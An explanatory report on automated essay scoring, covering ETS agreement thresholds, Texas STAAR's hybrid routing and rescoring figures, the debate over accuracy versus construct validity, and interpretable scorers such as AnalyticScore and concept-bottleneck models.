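In two of ETS's worked cases, the less transparent model faces a higher threshold. In the first, a simple model scores a high-stakes test of two writing tasks, using features that research has linked to writing quality. The reported score is the average of the model's score and a human's, and ETS considers a PRMSE of 0.75 sufficient. In the second, a complex model relies mostly on n-grams and supplies the only score. ETS chose a threshold of 0.80 on a closely related measure, even though each answer was one of many on a test with limited consequences. ETS says that 0.90 or even 0.95 might have been justified with fewer tasks and higher stakes.

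A neural scorer must agree more closely with human raters than a feature-based scorer used in the same way, because agreement has to make up for the missing evidence about what the model measures. Agreement can do this only if the raters follow the rubric and share no bias, as ETS acknowledges.

### Beyond the best test result

Madnani and Cahill (2018), both at ETS, argue in *Automated Scoring* that researchers who compete for the highest accuracy overlook most of what a working system needs. They describe several groups whose aims conflict. Test takers want to know why they got their scores, and the experts who write the questions want the model to cover the whole rubric. The company's business staff want a system that is fast and cheap to run. Researchers want agreement with human raters, so they tend to choose models that are harder to explain.

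A researcher would normally remove a feature that takes a lot of computing time and adds almost nothing to accuracy. But if the feature measures something important in the rubric, removing it leaves that quality out of the score, even though the accuracy figures barely change. This might happen with a measure of organization if well-organized essays also tend to have good grammar, because the grammar measures would predict scores almost as well without it.

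Madnani and Cahill also point out that automated scoring may not save any money on a small test. Estimating an exact-agreement rate of about 70% to within five percentage points takes roughly 320 essays scored by both the model and a person. That is a trivial share of the 400,000 essays in one Texas grade. A test with 1,000 essays a year would need about 240, nearly a quarter of the total, and more to get separate figures for different groups of students.

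Test developers can prevent some problems more easily while they are writing the question. If a reading passage is about a student whose name is unfamiliar, test takers will guess the student's gender and use different pronouns. This adds variation in vocabulary that is unrelated to the quality of the answers. Madnani and Cahill suggest choosing a name with a widely known gender.

### Which essays go to a person?

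Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports on 9.7 million written responses, including 3.2 million essays. The engine scored all of them, and its score was final for about 72%. People scored the other 28% without seeing the engine's scores, and the human score replaced the engine's. There were three reasons for sending a response to a person:

| Reason | Share of essays |
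|---|---|
| Random check | 9.0% |
| Unusual response or unusual score | 3.7% |
| Low confidence | 16.5% |

The confidence value comes from a separate regression, which uses the pattern of the models' outputs to predict whether the engine's score will match the final human score. Responses with confidence values in the lowest tenth go to a person. More than a tenth of the essays went to a person because Cambium retrained its models during the process and routed any essay that received a low value from either the old or the new version.

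This routing found essays that the engine scored less accurately. Averaged over the eight essay questions, the engine's score for ideas matched the human score exactly on 54% of the randomly chosen essays and 38% of the low-confidence ones. Many low-confidence essays are on the border between two scores. On the short answers, human readers also agreed with each other less often when confidence was low.

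Confidence here means the chance that the engine's score matches a human score, which may itself be wrong. If readers usually give a polished but empty essay a high score, the engine can do so with high confidence, and nobody will check the essay unless it falls into the random sample. An essay with its sentences out of order could also get a high score and go unchecked if the engine, like the fine-tuned models in earlier experiments, barely responds to sentence order.

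Simple rules give some responses a zero, with no human reader. An essay gets a zero if it has eight words or fewer, copies at least 80% of its text from the passage or question, or is blank, repetitive, mostly in Spanish or a refusal such as "I don't know". These rules scored about 10% of all essays in spring 2024, and over 15% in grade 3. Such rules are much easier to check than a statistical model, but a child who copied most of an answer and added one good sentence would get no credit for that sentence.

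### Monitoring and retraining

During the test, the state receives daily reports on how many responses go to human readers and how closely the engine's scores match theirs. In 2024, Cambium retrained every model a few days after testing ended, using about 2,500 to 8,100 newly scored responses for each essay question, and then rescored everything. The field-test essays dated from 2022, and the company wanted the final models to reflect how students were writing and how readers were scoring in spring 2024.

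If readers have become harsher since the field test, a model retrained on their new ratings will become harsher too, and its agreement with them will still look excellent. Florida Department of Education's *Scoring of B.E.S.T. Writing in 2023–2024 and Beyond* (2023), a plan for another engine from Cambium, includes a safeguard against this, which is to mix old and new responses in the training data and test the retrained model on a held-out sample of each. The old sample shows whether the model still follows the rubric as readers originally interpreted it, and the new one shows whether it works on current essays.

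The random sample is the best evidence of how the Texas engine performed, because the held-out sample from the retraining was easier, consisting mainly of essays on which two readers had agreed. The table compares the engine with human readers on the ideas scores in the random sample. The reported score is the sum of two readers' scores, which is more consistent than either one alone, so the third column estimates how well a second pair of readers would agree with the first. If the agreement between two readers is r, the standard formula for doubling the number of raters gives 2r / (1 + r).

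| Grade | QWK, two readers | QWK, two pairs of readers (estimate) | QWK, engine and final human score | Engine's average minus human average, in points out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.87 | +0.06 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | +0.12 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.86 | +0.02 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.05 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.90 | +0.09 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| 9 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.92 | +0.09 |
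| 10 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 | +0.11 |

The engine agreed with the final human score about as well as another pair of readers would have. This estimate is rough, partly because an expert reader settled any disagreement of more than one point. But it shows that Texas's official minimum for these summed scores, a QWK of 0.70, is undemanding, because a model could agree with the final score much less well than a second pair of readers and still pass. The engine far exceeded the minimum, yet 7% to 13% of its ideas scores differed from the human score by two points or more.

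### What kind of model does Texas use?

The engine is probably part neural network, though the evidence is indirect. The Texas Education Agency describes features of writing quality, such as syntax, spelling and paragraphing, and features of meaning. It calls the first of the engine's two models "classical". The Florida plan also describes two models in Cambium's engine. The classical model combines measures of writing quality with latent semantic analysis. The other is a language model that Cambium fine-tunes for each question. Much like BERT, it splits words into pieces and takes account of word order.

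According to Florida's plan, the language model usually outperforms the classical one. The Texas results fit this description, since the second model agreed with its reader better than the first model did with its own on all 16 combinations of essay question and trait. But the two states could have different versions, so Florida's plan doesn't establish what Texas uses.

Texas officials have stressed that the engine differs from generative AI such as ChatGPT because it does not "learn" from one response to the next. However, fine-tuned transformers and the language models behind chatbots also keep the same weights until someone retrains them, so this does not distinguish the engine from either. Cambium did retrain the Texas engine on that spring's responses, all at once instead of one by one.

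### Complaints and costs

Texas began using the engine in December 2023, and critics soon pointed to a jump in the number of zeros on written answers. State officials gave other explanations, including that many December test-takers are retaking the exam after a low score. The Texas Tribune (2024) noted that this did not apply to the Lewisville district, where high-school students on a different schedule take the test in December for the first time. Lewisville's superintendent, Lori Rapp, said districts had not seen in enough detail how the programming works. A policy specialist at a teachers' association thought parents and teachers would not trust the engine even if it worked as intended.

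The jump in zeros alone can't show whether the engine was at fault, because the students, the questions and the scoring method all changed between tests. Human scores for the December essays would separate these causes. The rubric may also explain some zeros. An essay with a controlling idea can still earn nothing for ideas if it is very poorly organized and developed, and it then automatically earns nothing for conventions.

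The state argues that the engine saves money and gets results to schools sooner. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports the state's estimate that scoring every essay by hand would require four to five times as many people and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. About 3.2 million students took the reading tests in spring 2026, so the extra cost would be roughly $5 to $6 per student if it all went to those tests.

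### Does rescoring show that the engine makes more mistakes?

In Texas, a district or parent who doubts a score can pay to have a person score the response again, and the state waives the fee if the score changes. Schools requested 2,758 reviews of written answers on reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the increase to districts hearing about the process from each other and from the press. The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reported that the reviews raised the state's official ratings of 11 districts.

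In 2026 the reviews raised more than 13,300 reading scores, about one for every five requests. The computer had given 58% of those scores and people had given 42%. That sounds like evidence against the engine, but it can't be interpreted without knowing how many of the challenged scores came from each. This table applies the figures to three possible divisions of the 64,489 requests, counting one response per request:

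| Share of challenged scores first given by computer | Computer scores raised | Human scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 17% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 72% | 17% | 31% |

The last row assumes that schools challenged computer and human scores in proportion to their numbers in spring 2024. In that case, reviewers would have raised human scores nearly twice as often as computer scores. But the engine sends people the borderline and unusual responses, where reviewers are more likely to overrule any scorer, so this difference wouldn't show that people score less accurately.

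Schools also chose which responses to submit, and the fee gives them a reason to choose ones that seem likely to gain. Even if human and computer scores were both right on average, some would be too low by chance. Teachers who pick out disappointing scores will pick many of these, and a second score will tend to be higher. If schools were more suspicious of computer scores, or more surprised by them, they would have selected computer-scored and human-scored responses differently. The success rate fell from roughly 31% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, perhaps because schools began to submit less promising cases.

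The second score isn't necessarily right either. In 2024, pairs of Texas readers gave the same essay the same score for ideas only 60% to 69% of the time, depending on the question. A new reader would therefore change many scores even if the first scorer had made no clear mistake.

According to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), scores changed on fewer than 0.5% of all written responses on the reading tests. Most responses were never rescored, so this figure is not an error rate. If a similar share of the unchallenged scores were too low, students whose schools did not request rescoring would keep those low scores.

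The random sample is better evidence on whether the engine is too harsh, because its responses were not chosen by schools or on the basis of the confidence value. In 2024 the engine's average score for ideas was higher than the human average on seven of the eight essay questions, and its average for conventions was higher on four and lower on four. All these differences were within 0.10 standard deviations. These results predate the 2026 requests by two years and compare the engine with ordinary readers. To find out whether the engine or the readers make more mistakes, the state could have experts rescore a random selection of engine-scored and reader-scored responses without knowing which were which.

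### What programmes disclose

Madnani and Cahill note that, under the 2014 *Standards*, a programme that scores complex responses by computer should document the algorithm's accuracy, the characteristics of responses at each score level, and the theoretical and empirical basis for using the algorithm. Texas has published its routing rules and a good deal on accuracy, including agreement for each question and for groups of students. It has published less about what determines a score. It describes the engine's features by category, whereas the experts who inspected e-rater could see the weight given to each dimension and object to it.

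Texas published its first description of the process in December 2023, the month it began using the engine. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Hybrid Scoring Resources Available* (2024), a presentation answering questions about the process was available by March 2024, after the first results had already caused complaints.

Some test providers state the limits of their evidence directly. *Operational validation evidence for the LanguageCert automated writing scoring system* describes its findings as a foundation for later work on precision and fairness, not a definitive evaluation.

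## Must a testing programme choose between accuracy and validity?

A testing programme does not always have to choose between accuracy and validity. The belief that it must combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- More accurate scorers are less transparent.
- More accurate scorers represent the construct less well, so their scores draw less on the qualities of good writing.
- A scorer that was accurate on past essays becomes less valid once writers adapt to it.

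Interpretable scorers have usually been slightly less accurate than opaque ones, and occasionally much less accurate on a single question. There is less evidence that greater accuracy itself makes a score a worse measure of writing. Test takers who adapt their writing to the scorer can undermine the validity of both kinds.

### Are more accurate scorers less transparent?

Ferrara and Qunbar (2022), in *Validity Arguments for AI‐Based Automated Scores*, argue that scoring engines should be as transparent and relevant to the construct as is currently feasible. They add this qualification because many engines need some hard-to-explain features to reach high accuracy.

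The claim that a testing programme must choose between accuracy and validity assumes that predicting ratings well requires patterns in the text that nobody has named and no readable calculation could capture. Researchers could test this by building the best readable scorer and the best opaque one from the same essays, tuning both with equal effort, and comparing them on new essays. The results would support the claim if the opaque scorer still predicted ratings better after years of work on the readable one, and refute it for that test if the readable scorer caught up.

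Few comparisons meet this standard. Li and Ng's graph-based model lost much of its accuracy without BERT's representation, but models built on text features did at least as well as neural networks on the 2024 Kaggle essays and on unfamiliar writing tasks. Using named features doesn't guarantee that people can follow a model's calculation. No teacher could follow the Kaggle model's combined vote by hand, for example.

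*Interpretability from the Ground Up* (Kim, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 US government competition to score students' written answers in mathematics. Several entries came close to human accuracy, but none met the organisers' criteria for interpretability. The result leaves open whether the competitors could have met those criteria with more effort.

### Do more accurate scorers measure writing less well?

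A scorer can gain accuracy by learning something outside the construct, as the earlier example of biased raters showed. To check whether this happens in practice, researchers need another measure of the same students' writing. If the more accurate of two scorers predicts that measure less well, its extra accuracy probably came from outside the construct.

Ben-Simon and Bennett had such a measure. They compared four versions of e-rater on two essays by each of 1,005 eighth-grade students. For 687 of the students, they also had estimates of writing performance based on two other tasks, which different people had scored. The original e-rater chose both its features and their weights statistically. The other three versions used 12 fixed features, with weights from either a regression or one of the two expert committees. Each cell gives the correlation for the first task and then the second.

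| Source of the score | With human ratings | With writing on other tasks | With essay length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features and weights chosen statistically | 0.66, 0.69 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.74, 0.81 |
| Fixed features, mostly statistical weights | 0.67, 0.72 | 0.49, 0.53 | 0.81, 0.84 |
| Fixed features, committee 1's weights | 0.66, 0.73 | 0.49, 0.53 | 0.87, 0.87 |
| Fixed features, committee 2's weights | 0.59, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.52 | 0.73, 0.76 |
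| Human rater | | 0.52, 0.56 | 0.57, 0.66 |

When ETS switched to the fixed features, which experts could more easily relate to good writing, agreement with raters and the prediction of other writing both improved slightly. Committee 2's weights lowered agreement with raters on both tasks, and on the first task they also lowered the correlation with other writing from 0.49 to 0.44.

In this study, the versions that agreed better with raters mostly predicted scores on other writing tasks better too. This is only moderate evidence against the claim, because all four versions belong to one program and the people who scored the other tasks may have shared the first raters' biases.

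Committee 2's weights did worse even though they matched what its members valued, and a further exercise suggests why. Ben-Simon and Bennett took essays for which a committee's weights gave a score far from the human rating and showed the committee both scores without saying which was which. The experts' judgments correlated between 0.71 and 0.86 with the human ratings, but only between 0.28 and 0.58 with the scores computed from their own weights. Selecting essays with such large discrepancies exaggerates the difference. Still, the experts mostly cited content and organization as their reasons, and they noticed essays that had earned a high machine score by restating the question. They had given organization a large weight, but the program's measure of organization didn't match what they meant by it.

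The shuffling experiments support the claim. The fine-tuned transformers agreed with raters much better than GPT-4 did, but their scores changed less when an essay's organization was disrupted.

### What happens when writers adapt?

Students' adaptation to a scorer reduces its validity if they find out what raises their scores, if doing it is easier than writing better, and if the scorer can't distinguish it from better writing. Some students also have to adapt more than others. Suppose a scorer uses only length, which correlates 0.60 with quality in past essays. If every student adds 100 words, all the scores rise but the correlation stays at 0.60. If a random half add one standard deviation of length, the correlation falls to 0.6 / √1.25, or 0.54. If they add two, it falls to 0.42. Students who can pay for coaching would gain at the expense of those who can't.

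The GRE essays from mainland China are the best real example, if coaching explains why e-rater scored them so much higher than human raters did. A testing programme can look for the same problem by having people score a random sample of essays every year. It can also check whether students whose machine scores have risen write better on tasks that the machine doesn't score. If only the machine scores improve, students have probably adapted to the machine.

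Publishing how a scorer works can make this worse. The developers of the BABEL generator worked from ETS's published description of e-rater. *Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing* (Aull, 2024) lists ways a student could use such knowledge, such as adding long words and connectives like "however", and avoiding sentence fragments or sentences that begin with "and". A neural scorer's weaknesses are harder to guess, but secrecy is poor protection, since triggers found on one ASAP task often worked on another. The better defence is to use measures that a student can raise only by writing better. A programme can publish these safely, because coaching students to raise them would also teach them to write better.

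### Why insist on measures linked to writing?

Critics and developers of automated scoring agree that matching human scores is not enough. Perelman, who argues against automated scoring, cites Attali and Burstein on this point. Attali and Burstein, like other researchers in the feature-based tradition, conclude that a score should come from measures with a stated link to writing ability. Randy Bennett and Isaac Bejar argued in 1998 that scoring should also affect the design of the test. As Kim and colleagues explain the idea, knowing what evidence a program reliably detects helps developers decide what to test and how to write the tasks.

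Ben-Simon and Bennett argue that how a computer reaches its scores matters even if the scores match human ones. They say explicit links between features and scores support construct validity, allow a more detailed description of how groups of students differ, and make results more credible to teachers and parents.

They also offer a reason not to treat the ratings as the final standard. Scoring organisations want raters to work fast and agree with each other, and grammar and spelling errors are quick to find and easy to agree on. Raters may therefore give these errors more weight than the rubric does. If so, the test measures the construct that raters apply in practice. A formula with weights set by experts at least lets people see and debate how the construct is defined. A programme that accepts this argument should be willing to lose some agreement with its raters.

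One reply is that crude features can leave out more of writing than a neural network does. A formula such as e-rater's can't respond to a quality nobody has written a measure for. According to Aull, Paul Deane and colleagues at ETS acknowledged that such systems don't explicitly evaluate the validity of an essay's reasoning, the strength of its evidence or the accuracy of its facts. A network that processes the whole text could respond to these. But shuffling sentences has only a small effect, so a network may not use everything it receives.

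Another reply is that human raters' reasons are also partly hidden. Aull writes that many teachers have learned to recognise good writing on sight rather than to analyse its language, and that raters tend to undervalue answers in non-standard English even when the content is equivalent. Relying on a single network is still riskier, because it applies the same mistake to every essay, whereas each human rater scores only a small share and some of the raters' peculiarities cancel out.

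### Can a classroom scorer do without construct validity?

In 2018, West-Smith, Butler and Mayfield argued that an automated scorer can be trustworthy without explicit construct validity, at least in a classroom. They thought the usual defences of such scorers, which rely on human-chosen features and the methods of large-scale testing, suited neither modern algorithms nor everyday teaching. Their example was Turnitin's Revision Assistant, which shows students predicted scores on several rubric traits and highlights sentences with suggestions. Students can revise and ask for new scores as often as they like.

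The argument is strongest where mistakes do little harm, as in a classroom. A teacher can overrule a bad score, the student can try again, and nobody is refused a university place. Justifying a classroom tool also requires evidence that students who use it become better writers, rather than evidence that a student's ability is a 4 out of 6. Researchers can test for that improvement directly without knowing what the network computes.

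The tool's own scores can't show whether it helps students write better. If the tool rewards length, a student who adds two empty sentences will appear to improve. A sound study would have people rate the drafts without knowing which came first, and then have the students write something new without the tool.

The reasons behind a score may also matter more in a classroom than in an exam. Kim and colleagues point out that feedback for learning has to help students understand how their work differs from the goal. An examinee who gets the right score for the wrong reason still gets the right result, but a student who uses that score as advice may try to fix the wrong part of the essay.

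*Supporting Students' Text-Based Evidence Use Via Formative Automated Writing and Revision Assessment* describes eRevise, another classroom system. Its developers started from the construct, in this case one part of argument writing, the use of evidence from a text, and built features that follow the human rubric. In a pilot in seven grade 5 and 6 classrooms, students used evidence better after they received feedback and revised, though some of the improvement might have come from writing a second draft even without feedback. The current version also assesses whether students' revisions follow the feedback.

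### What do writing scholars object to?

Many writing scholars object to machine scoring, however accurate it is. In the work Aull reviews, they argue that writing is an action. A person writes to particular readers for a purpose, and the same sentence can succeed in one situation and fail in another. A program that analyses only the text can't judge whether the letter about computers would persuade the editor of a local newspaper. Human readers can imagine that editor, and Deane and colleagues found that such readers can attend to critical thinking in complex, source-based writing tasks.

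Part of this objection applies to the test rather than the machine. No editor receives the letter, and a human rater with a rubric and a few minutes per essay also does little more than look for the expected parts. Aull accepts that human scorers can also end up hunting for errors. The review does not recommend ignoring the technology, since it is already widespread and could reduce some human bias if developers can isolate the features of non-standard English and adjust for them.

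Automated scoring may also affect writing and teaching. Aull argues that every scoring tool defines what counts, and that if its score is the only one, whatever it doesn't measure seems not to count. If the tool measures sentence variety but not the use of evidence, teachers have a reason to spend lessons on sentence variety instead. In a related criticism of Turnitin's plagiarism software, Jordan Canzonetta and Vani Kannan found that the company's publicity portrayed students as people who need regulating and teachers as their regulators.

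That is an analysis of publicity, and it doesn't show what teachers did. Human-scored timed tests also encourage formulaic essays, so researchers have to separate the effect of machine scoring from the effect of the test. Texas created an opportunity to do this when it moved most of its scoring from people to a program. Researchers could compare the writing that teachers assigned there before and after the change with assignments in a state that kept human scoring.

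### Trait scores and a readable formula

Li and Ng complain in their 2024 paper that the standard way to publish in the field is now to build a sophisticated neural model that outperforms other models on ASAP. Older research on features at least showed which ones were useful. Li and Ng want researchers to analyse a model's errors and report where an improvement comes from, for example whether it is confined to stories or to essays with rare scores.

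Li and Ng also propose scoring each trait separately and computing the holistic score from the trait scores, an idea from the earliest scoring programs. With a weighted sum, anyone could see how much a low score for organization lowered a student's holistic score. The traits might also help on new writing tasks, since organization matters in any persuasive essay. The main obstacle is that traits concerned with content, such as persuasiveness, are hard to score accurately. Li and Ng suggest giving a large language model the rubric for each of these traits.

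Li and Ng's 2025 results show why accuracy on a content trait needs careful interpretation. On the four ASAP tasks based on a text, their model had a QWK of 0.749 for adherence to the question, compared with 0.687 for language, which covers grammar and spelling. The model had the higher QWK for adherence even though it never receives the question. It may have learned from other students' essays what an answer to that question usually contains, or it may rely on correlations between traits. Human scores for adherence and language correlate at 0.78, and every pair of traits in the data correlates at 0.6 or more.

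When traits correlate this highly, a readable formula loses little accuracy, but it is also less informative than it looks. If two traits correlate at 0.85, a formula that weights them 70 to 30 and one that weights them 30 to 70 produce scores that correlate at 0.97. A programme could use either with almost the same accuracy, so agreement with raters would hardly show which weighting was right.

Chaudhary and colleagues measured the cost of a design of this kind by comparing EssayCBM, which computes the grade from eight concept scores, with networks that predict the grade directly:

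| Network | Correct grades, direct | Correct grades, through concepts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.7% | 81.1% |
| RoBERTa | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| GPT-2 | 78.1% | 79.0% |
| LSTM | 79.4% | 80.2% |

Using the concepts lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, and three of the four networks gained slightly. These differences are probably noise. Six of the eight unrounded figures are exact fractions of 228, which suggests that the test set had about that many essays. If so, BERT would have scored one more essay correctly with the concepts, and RoBERTa three fewer. On a measure that weights rare and common grades equally, RoBERTa lost 3.1 points and BERT gained 2.4.

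*REC-CBM* (2026) explains the appeal of this design, known as a concept bottleneck. The concept scores determine the grade, whereas an explanation written afterwards does not. But the scores may not mean what their names suggest. Chaudhary and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce the concept labels, so a high score for critical thinking, one of the eight concepts, means that Gemini would probably have scored the essay highly on it. They also trained the network to predict the concepts and the grade together, so training can shift a concept score away from its label if this makes the predicted grade more accurate. The "critical thinking" score could then include some information about length. Training the concept scores alone, and fitting the formula to the grades afterwards, would show how much of the accuracy depends on such shifts.

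### Language models that extract named features

Kim and colleagues limit what the language model does still further. Their scorer, AnalyticScore, works in three steps:

1. A language model goes through students' answers to a question and lists 15 statements that such answers make.
2. For each new answer, a language model records a 2 if the answer contains a direct paraphrase of the statement, a 1 for a partial paraphrase and a 0 for none.
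3. A regression trained on human scores gives each result a weight, adds up the weights and compares the total with a set of thresholds.

One question requires students to explain how pandas and koalas are alike and how both differ from pythons. Suppose an answer gets 1.2 for clearly stating that pandas and koalas eat only one kind of plant, 0.4 for partly stating that pythons eat many things, and nothing for the rest, for a total of 1.6. If the threshold is 1.5 for a score of 2 and 2.4 for a 3, the answer gets a 2. A teacher who thinks the remark about pythons deserves full credit can change that entry and recalculate the score by hand.

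The researchers tested AnalyticScore on ten questions in science and reading, with answers of one to five sentences. The table shows the average QWK:

| Scorer | All ten | Science | Informational texts | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human raters | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned with the rubric | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
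| AnalyticScore | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 with rubric and scored examples | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

AnalyticScore, the readable model, averaged 0.06 below the best opaque model. The difference varied greatly by question, from 0.06 above to 0.18 below. One likely reason is that a weighted sum can't represent a rule such as "no more than a 1 unless the answer mentions both animals", and Kim and colleagues agree that their regression may miss the logic of complex questions. AnalyticScore still did much better than GPT-4.1 scoring the answers directly.

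Seven people with teaching experience repeated the second step on 150 pairs of answers and statements. A small model that had learned the step from a larger one agreed with their majority judgment at a QWK of 0.90 in science, 0.72 on informational texts and 0.81 on literature. The extracted features therefore mostly measure what their labels describe, which nobody has shown for EssayCBM's concepts.

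The average drop of 0.06 on short answers may not carry over to essays. Fifteen statements can cover most of what students write about pandas, but there are countless good arguments about computers, and a list of statements doesn't record how well a student connects them. The closest evidence from essays is encouraging. Eltanbouly and colleagues' record-setting cross-task scorer has a similar design, as does Walsh and Ivan's scorer for responses about interpersonal situations. The latter was built from 26,571 responses and performed about as well as human raters, though Walsh and Ivan note that such systems often still trail fine-tuned transformers.

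Kim and colleagues warn that a readable scorer can create "a false sense of validity" if nobody uses the explanations to audit it. A regression on statements unrelated to the construct would be just as easy to read. Kim and colleagues could not check whether their own statements matched what each question was meant to test, because they had no access to the test's design documents.

### Holding down the effect of length

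The simplest constraint is to limit the weight given to word count, but the e-rater study shows how this can fail. Committee 1 cut that weight from 30% to 19%, yet the scores' correlation with length rose, from 0.81 to 0.87 on the first task. The committee had also given more weight to the two features for organization and development, which together nearly duplicate word count. Committee 2 cut the weight of word count to 2%, but its scores still correlated more strongly with length than human ratings did.

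A more reliable method is to adjust the finished score. With scores and lengths in standard units, the programme subtracts b times the length from each essay's score. The published correlations for the first task, using e-rater's statistical weights, show roughly what this would cost:

- correlation with length = (0.81 − b) / √(1 + b² − 1.62b)
- correlation with ratings = (0.67 − 0.57b) / √(1 + b² − 1.62b)

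With b = 0.40, the correlation with length falls to 0.57, the same as for human ratings, and the correlation with ratings falls from 0.67 to 0.62. On the second task, the same adjustment lowers the correlation with ratings from 0.72 to 0.66. Removing all influence of length (b = 0.81) would reduce the correlation with ratings on the first task to 0.36. That loss would not be worthwhile, because much of what a longer essay adds is presumably real development.

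Matching the weight that human raters give to length is only a convenient target, because raters may give length too much credit. But the method requires only the score and the word count, so it works equally well on a neural scorer whose workings nobody can interpret.

### Combining scorers

A programme can also add a second scorer to measure what the main one misses. In the earlier example with invented variances, one model left out argument, and its scores correlated 0.77 with ratings and 0.67 with essay quality. If the programme adds a separate argument score, half of whose variance is noise, and sets its weight by regression on the ratings, the combined score correlates 0.84 with ratings and 0.77 with quality. Accuracy and validity both rise, even though the new measure is poor.

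In practice, combining scorers has produced smaller gains. Adding human-chosen features to BERT's representation raised the QWK of Li and Ng's model by only 0.008, perhaps because the features measured qualities that BERT already captured. To be useful, a second scorer has to measure something different. People could score the argument while a program scores the language, which suits the strengths of each but gives up much of the saving from automation. Using a language model with a rubric to score the argument would be cheaper.

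If well-argued essays are usually well written too, a regression on holistic ratings may give the argument score almost no weight, because the language score already predicts the rating. Experts would then have to set a minimum weight, and the programme could report how much this reduced agreement with the ratings. Matched pairs of essays, with strong and weak reasons in similar language, would show whether the combined score covers more of the construct.
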